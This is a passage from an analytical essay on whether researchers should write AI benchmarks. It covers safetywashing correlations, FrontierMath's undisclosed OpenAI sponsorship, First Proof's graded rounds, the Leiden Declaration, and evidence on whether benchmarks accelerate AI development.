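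Knowing how people use a model can also change what a safety score means. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. In every 100,000 requests, the model would therefore comply with roughly one harmful request about self-harm and about seven hateful ones. The estimated exposure differs sixfold even though the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

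A third group hopes that safety benchmarks will start a "race to the top". *Race to the Top*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such benchmarks would let researchers see which methods work, give regulators something to use in audits, and create professional incentives to work on safety. It suggests they could attract Chinese researchers in particular, since anyone can try to beat a published score. It says researchers should first define honesty and power-seeking more clearly, which MASK later did for honesty. The Center for AI Safety offered up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas.

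Such a race would improve only what the benchmarks cover. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed tested only known risks that their creators had specified in advance. A developer could do well on all of these and still miss a new kind of failure.

### Which benchmarks companies choose

Contributing to a benchmark can change what companies build only if they adopt it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 models that 11 leading American, European and Chinese developers released in 2025. They read the main announcement for each model and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They also looked up who had created each benchmark and what its creators claimed it measured.

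Developers mentioned 231 benchmarks in the announcements, and their choices varied widely. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, a set of problems from a 2025 American school mathematics competition, appeared in just under half of the announcements, the tenth most common in about a quarter, and the fifteenth in 16%.

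An outsider can't use this to estimate how likely a company is to adopt a new test, because the study left out every benchmark that no company mentioned. But getting one company's attention usually isn't enough, it seems, to make others compete on a benchmark, since only 37% of the benchmarks that one developer highlighted were also highlighted by another.

Outsiders can still contribute, though their position seems to be getting weaker. Of the 231 benchmarks on which developers tested their own models, the developers had wholly or partly created 36. The other 195 came from elsewhere, including other companies. Of all the benchmark authors, 44% worked in industry and 39% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49% and 33%. These percentages count people, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them far more than one with five.

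What a test measures probably matters more to companies than who wrote it. Companies quickly adopted new tests of AI agents, including 12 benchmarks of strategic planning that all came out in 2025. But none of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues studied addressed bias, potential harms or safety. Companies usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, which the study did not cover. It would also have missed xAI's use of MASK in a policy document. A critic's test may therefore have a better chance of appearing in a company's safety documents than in its advertising. Fewer customers and journalists read safety documents, so rivals feel less pressure to match the score.

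A benchmark's quality seems to affect its use less than a careful test writer might hope. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after this report.

Creators also cannot control what a company uses their test to show. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was created to help researchers practise supervising AI systems whose answers are hard to check. Companies made it one of the most popular ways to advertise how much their models know, so researchers who wrote questions for it to help people control AI also contributed to that advertising.

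### Safetywashing

GPQA is an example of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, in which developers or researchers present a gain in general ability as progress on safety. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a company can raise its score just by training a larger model. The critic who wrote the benchmark has then given the company a safety claim to advertise without changing what it builds.

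In 2024, Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested how common this was. They converted the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, to a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best separated the models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores and served as a measure of general capability. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

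| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts don't settle the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
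| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Higher scores on the safety benchmarks indicate safer models, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score as less safe. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the top four are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

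The choice of scoring rule alone can make a more accurate model look better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. For a perfectly calibrated model with constant confidence p, this is p(1 − p), so the first model scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09. The second scores better only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone.

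These correlations are old and come from models much weaker than today's. They also don't show that the high-scoring properties are worthless. People benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, even if that comes from general progress. But if the improvement would have come anyway, a researcher who wrote the test to redirect development has changed little.

Later work suggests that the problem remains. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on the accuracy part of BBQ, a test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Outsiders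 got companies to adopt a bias test, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. But a rising score may mostly show better reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, which makes it easier for a company to choose a flattering one. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. The rankings may differ because concepts such as bias have several parts.

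*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B did best at avoiding harmful tasks on one benchmark and worst at recognising harmless behaviour on another. It is a small model and may have avoided some of the harmful tasks because it couldn't complete them.

One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of flagged records that are unsafe with the share of unsafe records that the model flags. A program that always answers "unsafe" can't distinguish the two kinds of record, but it gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

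Researchers can catch many of these faults before they publish a test. They can run it on existing models, calculate its correlation with capability, and check what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Desai and colleagues released their data partly to make such checks easier. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a test is good, since random scores would also produce one. MASK is a better example, because its creators designed it to separate honesty from accuracy and then checked that larger models didn't automatically score higher.

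Instructions about how to use a test are a weaker safeguard. BBQ includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear ones as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between scores on the clear questions and capability.

### When a better product strengthens the company

A test that works as its author hoped makes the next model behave better, which gives the company a better product to sell. If companies want AI to be only just safe enough, as Polak suspects, a critic who fixes the worst faults may be helping them.

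Klein and colleagues warn humanities scholars about a related danger, which the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls elite capture. Powerful institutions praise a group's contributions and take credit for them while controlling the resources that the group needs. An AI company could advertise its model's cultural sensitivity while universities closed the departments whose scholars had taught the company what to test. Klein and colleagues want technical researchers to treat humanities scholars as equal partners, with funding and credit, but this would not make the company less powerful.

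Supporters of steering can answer that the product affects people whether or not objectors contribute. If a hospital has already bought a chatbot that misunderstands a patient's dialect, the patient is better off when the next version understands her, even if the supplier also sells more copies. An objector who leaves the fault alone to weaken the company is asking her to go on being misunderstood.

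This answer is most convincing when the fault wasn't hurting sales. If the hospital would have cancelled its contract over the chatbot's mistakes, fixing them may keep a product in use that would otherwise have failed. But if the people who suffer have no say in the purchase, the company can keep selling a faulty product, and leaving the fault unfixed achieves very little.

Facial recognition is a harder case. The people the programs misidentified were mostly not the customers, so the errors might not have hurt sales. But if better accuracy leads to more surveillance, as Buolamwini expected, a test that improved accuracy could harm the people it was meant to help. Making a product work better doesn't resolve an objection to its purpose.

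Honesty benchmarks pose a similar difficulty for objectors who fear a catastrophe, because an honest model is easier to supervise but also easier to sell. A test like WMDP gives a company less to sell, because the company improves its result by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or stopping the model from using it. The company can still advertise the result as evidence of responsibility, but most customers get no new ability from it.

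## Contributing on stated terms: FrontierMath, First Proof and the Leiden Declaration

On a middle view, researchers who distrust AI companies can contribute to a benchmark if they know whom they are working for and keep some control over the test. Before writing any questions, they would ask who is paying, who will own the questions, who will see the answers, and what the sponsor may do with them.

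Mathematicians have argued about these conditions more openly than anyone else, mainly because many FrontierMath contributors could not have answered those four questions.

### What FrontierMath's contributors knew

In 2024 Epoch AI recruited mathematicians to write original problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve and that a computer could grade. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 LessWrong post by a user called meemi, contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Meemi thought most contributors believed that Epoch would keep the questions and answers private and that nobody else would run the test. A commenter who had looked at Epoch's job advertisements put the pay at $300 to $1,000 a problem.

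OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI ordered 300 problems and owns them all. It also has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

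Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model, and that OpenAI used the result in its marketing. Also on 20 December, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. Epoch explained this in January, after meemi's post.

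Epoch's two explanations don't quite match. Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming the company and detailing its access. Epoch did tell some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without saying which. But in that case it could have told all of them, and that would have been enough for many objectors to decide whether to contribute. Besiroglu called the inconsistent disclosure a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

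meemi quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI as writing that the company had not used FrontierMath to develop its o1 and o3 models. meemi had spread a rumour to the contrary and accepted that it was wrong if McAleese was right. The denial was plausible because the mathematicians had started writing the problems only around September. But it covered only those two models, and meemi expected OpenAI to use the problems to develop later ones. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

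meemi thought it "definitely true" that some contributors would have declined if they had known about OpenAI. meemi also pointed out that many people will work for less if they think they are helping a nonprofit that lives mostly on philanthropy. Anyone who accepted a lower fee for that reason gave OpenAI a discount without knowing it. Kevin Buzzard, who felt tricked, had a different complaint. He had told a journal how hard the problems were, and the company that owned them then advertised its score.

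Some people thought the reaction was excessive. Rute (2025) noted that researchers had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google DeepMind when they said they tried not to train on other mathematics benchmarks. Rute expected the FrontierMath results to largely hold up under scrutiny.

### The secrecy and the work

If Epoch had told every contributor everything in September 2024, nobody could have complained about being misled, but Polak's objection that the benchmark gives developers an attractive target would be just as strong. If the secret sponsor had instead been a charity that never showed the problems to a developer, the contributors would still have a complaint against Epoch, but they would have done far less to help an AI company.

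Commenters on meemi's post disagreed about what was wrong with the arrangement. One objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's money or its access to the solutions. Another thought the access was the most harmful part, because OpenAI could test many small or half-trained models on the questions instead of getting one score for each finished model. On this view, contributors who had hoped to warn of danger had instead helped to bring it closer. A third understood this worry but still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm because it informed the world, though this commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake by keeping the arrangement secret.

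Contributors give informed consent if they know the facts that would change their decision. An objector who fears an AI catastrophe mainly needs to know which developers will hold the questions, while one who objects to unfair pay needs to know who will profit. Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they take part, which covers most of these facts.

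The timing matters because a mathematician cannot take back a problem that the sponsor has already read. Epoch said it was contacting its contributors individually to address their concerns, but they had already lost the chance to refuse.

### FrontierMath's later versions

Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12 others, meaning 42% had contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that 338 problems remain, that 12 of them are public, and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. The secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, since outside mathematicians could inspect only a dozen problems.

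A newer project, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has different terms. Its problems are unsolved, so there are no secret solutions for a sponsor to own. Programs called verifiers check any proposed answer, and anyone can buy access to these programs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work.

In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the mathematicians on the editorial board explain what they hope to gain. Thomas Bloom thinks the collection will help guide AI in a direction that interests mathematicians. Dan Romik points out that solving any of the problems would also contribute to mathematics, which isn't true when a problem's author already knows the answer.

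These terms should satisfy an objector who dislikes one company having a private advantage. They are less reassuring to someone who fears faster AI progress, because any developer can buy a verifier, which grades answers automatically. The problems also stop being poor training material once models begin to solve them.

### First Proof without a sponsor

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved each answer in roughly five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They put the proofs online in encrypted form and promised to unlock them about a week later, on 13 February. Until then, anybody could try the questions with any AI system.

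Nobody funded this round of First Proof, and none of the eleven researchers worked for or advised an AI company during the project. Everyone got the questions at the same time. The questions were also poorly suited to training, because there were only ten and an expert has to read each proof. The paper notes that FrontierMath answers, by contrast, are numbers or formulas, which a computer can grade and a developer can therefore use for reinforcement learning.

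Even so, the organisers did not have complete control over the questions. They had tried about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing the ten. They turned off the option to share data for training, but Google would still keep the questions for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. OpenAI entered a model it was still training. The Sociable reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one.

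The organisers wanted to know what AI could do without an expert's guidance, and OpenAI's entry didn't show this clearly. The company said it had used "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. Pachocki admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". Harris calls the human help strictly against the rules, but the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people used the problems. They had asked only that participants "ideally" share complete transcripts, and they had no way to disqualify an entry or determine how much of it was the model's own work.

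OpenAI also said it had prompted several versions of the model during training. This shows that a developer can use a public test on unfinished models within days, even without an agreement with the people who wrote the test, though it doesn't mean OpenAI trained on the questions.

### The organisers take over the testing

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. The organisers kept the ten new problems private until testing ended. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. It had to use publicly available models, and its makers had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs. Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training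 data and formal grading by mathematicians.

| Round | Systems | Problems solved | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Open to anyone | At least 6 of 10 by all systems together, without formal grading | None |
| June 2026 | Four | 7 of 10 by at least one system; 6 or 7 by the best; 4 or 5 by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Five | All 10 by at least one system; 9 by the best; 7 by GPT-6 Astra | Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, plus support from Google.org |

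The ranges for June come from Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, which explains that some proofs were on the border between minor and major errors. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that uses several companies' models together, was the best system in both graded rounds. It cost $1,888 to run in October, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

First Proof thus went from having no industry money to asking for donations from the companies whose systems it was considering. The companies attach no conditions to these donations. First Proof uses them to create problems and assess solutions, including the referees' grants that Weinreich criticises, but not to pay its editors or directors. Anthropic donated in June without entering a system, so its donation was not a fee for a place in the test.

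Even a donor who attaches no conditions can decide not to give again. First Proof will need money for the round it plans for January 2027, but it has other funders, so losing one company's donation might not stop the project.

According to First Proof (2026), the October round also had support from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A mathematician who wrote a problem for the unfunded round in February might object to military money in October. Contributors therefore need to ask about the terms each time, even if they trust the organisers.

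The organisers turned down offers to test the companies' internal models because they wanted results about systems that mathematicians could use. But Scientific American reports that internal systems had vastly outperformed public ones in February. Someone who contributes in order to warn the public about the most capable models would therefore learn less from a test that excludes internal systems.

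The contributors were able to test whether models credit other people's work, which mathematicians care about and companies rarely advertise. Richard Schwartz supplied a problem closely related to a theorem he had recently published. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof. One of those three reused his terminology and labels without citing him, and the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. In October, First Proof scored attribution separately and found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before, though only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations. These results don't show whether the earlier criticism caused the improvement.

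### What companies still gained

OpenAI got publicity from the February round within a week. The later rounds were more useful to companies because First Proof published the referees' reports. In June, the referees graded 39 solutions and wrote at least two reports on each. They noted, for example, that models explained the routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones. Companies would normally have to pay specialists for such feedback.

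The reports may also help people automate the grading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems checked the proofs from First Proof and were scored against the human referees' verdicts. A reliable automatic checker would save mathematicians a lot of tedious work, and it would also let developers train models on proofs that only people can grade now. First Proof's format made its problems hard to use for training, but its published results could help remove that obstacle.

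This benefit is available to academics and every developer, and thirty problems in three rounds add little to what companies already have. But an objector who joins First Proof still gives companies something.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks of mathematicians

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the closest thing mathematicians have to a common position. A working group of 16 people published it on 2 June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

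The Leiden Declaration warns that "by failing to act," mathematicians risk becoming complicit in supporting technologies that threaten much more than mathematics. The threats it lists are warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. Most theories of complicity start with something a person contributed, but this passage criticises inaction. The warning could therefore apply to a mathematician who quietly declines every benchmark, and might not apply to one who writes problems but also campaigns for regulation.

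The Leiden Declaration also tells mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". This supports an objector's right to leave a project. But it doesn't specify which work is harmful, so Polak and a First Proof referee could both agree with it.

The advice on partners is more demanding. Mathematicians should enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, which include crediting authors, letting others verify results, and leaving mathematicians free to choose their research questions. FrontierMath did badly by this standard in 2024, since its contributors couldn't verify who owned their work and outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's score. First Proof does much better because it publishes nearly everything.

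The declaration is less clear about whether a partner must respect these values in the rest of its business. It accuses AI developers in general of exploiting access to published mathematics and, in some cases, of violating copyright. If a partner's whole conduct counts, mathematicians may have to turn down every large developer, and perhaps First Proof should return its donations. If only the joint project counts, a company with a poor record could still be an acceptable partner if the project's terms are good.

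The declaration also demands "freedom of conscience" for people who work with companies, so that employees and contributors can openly discuss a company's actions and priorities. According to The Decoder, the confidentiality agreements for FrontierMath covered only the problems, so contributors were free to criticise OpenAI. But this freedom was much less useful to contributors who didn't know about OpenAI's role, because they had no reason to look into its policies.

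In its advice to mathematical organisations, the Leiden Declaration also says that nobody should use material as training data without consent. It asks these organisations to draft sample licences, protect authors' rights, and help researchers get legal representation when they work with companies, because the companies usually have the stronger bargaining position.

The Leiden Declaration never mentions benchmarks by name and doesn't settle whether mathematicians should write them. A mathematician who refuses could cite its complaint that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning. It also explains that developers value mathematics because computers can check formal proofs, providing endless feedback for training, and that some of the resulting models have military uses. A mathematician who contributes could cite its advice to stay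 informed about what the tools can do, and its request that governments consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The working group probably could not have agreed on a rule. Harris, who belonged to it, writes in *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Two other members, Johannes Schmitt and David Holmes, are also on the ProofCouncil team listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). That team built a system that gets better results from the models of the AI companies the declaration warns about.

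### Six terms and how far contributors can enforce them

These cases suggest six terms that an objector might ask for.

| Term | FrontierMath in 2024 | First Proof in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors know who pays and who has access | Many did not | The report names the donors and explains how it uses their money |
| No developer owns the questions | OpenAI owned them | No developer did |
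| Developers lack some or all of the answers | OpenAI was to lack the solutions to 50 problems | Organisers kept all the solutions private until after the tests |
| No developer has exclusive access | OpenAI did | Everyone got the problems and solutions together |
| Developers may not train on the material | OpenAI made a verbal promise | No restriction after publication |
| Organisers and contributors may publish and criticise | Epoch could publish scores but needed permission to name OpenAI | Organisers published the problems, solutions, reports and logs |

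Contributors can best enforce the first term before they start, by refusing to work until the organiser answers, though a secrecy clause may prevent it from doing so. A commenter on meemi's post suggested asking organisations whether they had any undisclosed funders and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A cautious contributor can learn a lot even from "can't reply".

Disclosure rules also need to cover past and future ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a standard under which evaluators are asked only whether they currently work for the company they are testing. Someone who left last month or is negotiating for a job there can truthfully say no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about interests from the previous 48 months. First Proof's rule also covers too short a period. Contributors to the second round promised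 not to work for or advise AI companies from March to September 2026, but the rule allowed them to do so in February or October.

Ownership matters because the owner usually sets the other terms. Epoch could not share FrontierMath with a university without OpenAI's permission. A contributor could keep the copyright and license the problem for testing only. This would help if a company copied the text, but copyright does not protect the mathematical idea, so the company could write a similar problem.

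Keeping the answers from developers is more reliable than a promise, because a company can't train on answers it doesn't have. But a small holdout set is a weak check on cheating. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 25% on both the 250 problems OpenAI has solutions to and the 50 it doesn't. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or 6.7 percentage points, so the scores could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. If training on the known solutions had raised the score on those problems from 20% to 25%, comparing the two scores would probably not reveal it.

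Objectors will disagree with one another about exclusive access. Someone who worries about concentrated power should prefer a test available to every developer over one that only OpenAI can use. Someone who worries about acceleration may think it worse to help five companies than one, and would rather no developer had the questions.

A ban on training is the hardest term to enforce. One FrontierMath contributor said that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders may have no way to check it and companies often don't notice what they are training on. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower exposed a violation. Even a company that kept a promise not to train on the problems could still use them to choose between two versions of a model. An objector who wants to prevent this would also need to ask for a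 ban on internal testing, which would be just as hard to check.

The freedom to publish is easiest to protect when organisers don't need the company's cooperation. First Proof tests models that anyone can pay to use, so companies can't threaten to withhold access to secret ones. Evaluators who work inside a company are in a weaker position. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what such reviewers could publish until at least early October, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both had recently promised to let reviewers work freely. Anthropic said that its previous reviewers decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts.

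Contributors also need to know what they may say. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a participant's account of preparing the second round, Gilbert was unsure whether participants could reveal if First Proof had chosen their problems. The uncertainty did no harm here, but a contributor who wants to criticise a sponsor should have the rules on what they may say in writing.

### The refuser's reply

Polak and Chu could accept that all six terms are improvements and still refuse to contribute, because the terms govern how a developer gets help but not what it is building. They would say that if the developer's aim is wrong, a fair contract doesn't change that.

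Informed consent doesn't resolve this objection, because it protects only the person who consents. A mathematician who understands exactly how OpenAI will use her problems hasn't been deceived, but if those problems help cause a catastrophe, the people harmed won't have consented. Being better informed may even make her more responsible, because she can no longer say she didn't know.

Defenders of the middle position can answer that some terms reduce how much a contribution helps the developer. A developer can use 250 problems every day if it holds them with their solutions, but not if it only receives a single score from an independent tester. The terms can also change who benefits. OpenAI learned from First Proof's reports, but so did mathematicians deciding whether to trust OpenAI's models.

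Refusers can reply that the companies still benefit from the score. First Proof announced in an October headline that leading AI systems had solved up to nine of ten research problems. The organisers also reported the systems' poor citations and weak writing, but a company can quote the score and leave out these flaws. Chu's warning that even a sober assessment feeds hype applies equally to honest and misleading tests.

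The strength of this reply depends on the objection. Someone who mainly objects that companies take mathematicians' work without credit, consent or fair pay could reasonably contribute on good terms, because those terms address most of the complaint. For someone who fears an AI catastrophe, the most important terms are those that keep the questions and answers away from developers, because disclosure and fair pay would leave her better informed and better treated without reducing the risk.

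## Do benchmarks speed up AI development?

Polak thinks FrontierMath is dangerous because it gives developers a target. A common reply is that developers already have many targets, so one more public test changes almost nothing. Whether an objector should worry about contributing depends largely on which view is right.

A benchmark accelerates AI if it makes more capable systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. It could do this in three ways:

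- It shows researchers where a model is weak, and tells them quickly whether a change has helped.
- It attracts money and rivalry, because investors, customers and competitors read the scores.
- Developers train models on its tasks, or copy the format and produce thousands more.

Benchmarks as a whole have almost certainly sped up AI. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls competition over scores the main way machine learning advances. Researchers often tried new designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and then scaled up the promising ones to the much larger ImageNet, which saved them from spending heavily on bad ideas.

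Hardt also gives a reason to doubt that any single benchmark matters so much. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Another large set of labelled pictures would therefore probably have led researchers to the same designs, although somebody would still have had to make it.

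### Do developers need outside tests?

Developers write their own tests. OpenAI says it will keep investing in privately written benchmarks, such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noticed "substantially more in-housing" of training tasks, which companies do partly to keep their priorities secret. There are also many public tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025.

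Yet developers seem to find outside help useful. OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems, and when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it also asked industry and academia to write private benchmarks. Its own tests apparently didn't cover everything it wanted to measure.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems still can't keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark tests this ability. If so, whoever writes that benchmark could speed up AI development considerably. But the benchmark may instead be missing because AI systems lack the ability, since researchers have little reason to write a test that every model would fail completely.

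Companies' public statements about how they use benchmarks don't settle whether benchmarks speed up AI development. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the benchmark is meant to track and forecast how well models can act on their own. It doesn't describe researchers using the benchmark to choose between two versions of a model, though Wei considered this kind of guidance a key function of any benchmark.

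### Scores, money and rivals

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) think benchmarks have "accelerated iteration and competition". Their paper, *Benchmarking is Broken*, says companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that companies' claims to have the best model are almost always claims about benchmarks, and that the scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings.

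This shows that companies value scores as advertising, but not that the scores bring in money developers wouldn't otherwise have had. Investors can also look at sales and try the products. Hardt mentions that news of a small company beating a giant on reasoning benchmarks shook the world's stock markets, but a shock to share prices isn't new investment in AI. Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks in 2025's announcements were used by only one developer, so most benchmarks don't start a race either. Money and rivalry has the weakest evidence of the three routes to acceleration.

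### Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74%

Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* recruited contributors by appealing to the public interest, telling experts that humanity must keep a good understanding of what AI can do. It asked for any question that would "genuinely impress you if an AI could solve it", and strongly encouraged question writers to be at least PhD students or to have five years' experience in a technical job.

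Few contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made much money. One of the top contributors had 14 questions accepted and won $500 in total, according to their web page. Another wrote in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the $500,000 prize fund had seemed incredibly generous until Scale AI, the exam's co-organiser, sold a 49% stake in itself. Scale was also one of the largest suppliers of training data to AI developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put its 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, which is equivalent to the whole prize fund about every three hours.

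Scores then rose quickly, though the figures come from different kinds of test.

| Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Organisers |
| o1 | 8.0% | Organisers |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | Organisers, after publishing the questions |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Organisers, after publishing the questions |
| Grok 4 | 44.4% | xAI, announced in July 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Anthropic, with tools, announced in November 2026 |

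The organisers gave every model the same instructions, whereas xAI and Anthropic reported their own results. A model with tools may be able to run calculations or look things up, so 74.2% and 8% aren't quite comparable. The exam also shrank from 3,000 questions in an early version to 2,500. FutureHouse found that many of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

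*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that the first scores were also low partly by design, because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. Wohnig and colleagues point out that this gives any new model an artificial advantage. Suppose that two equally good models each correctly answer a random half of a large pool of questions. If the organisers keep only the questions that the first model fails, it scores 0% and the second scores about 50%.

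This can't explain most of the rise in scores. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the organisers published the questions, so its developer could have trained on them, yet it scored no better than o1. Neither the selection of questions nor access to them guaranteed a high score. Models did get much better at hard academic questions between early 2025 and late 2026, but they might have done so without the exam.

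### SWE-bench and its imitators

The case of SWE-bench offers better evidence that benchmarks help developers, because other researchers described how they turned its format into training material.

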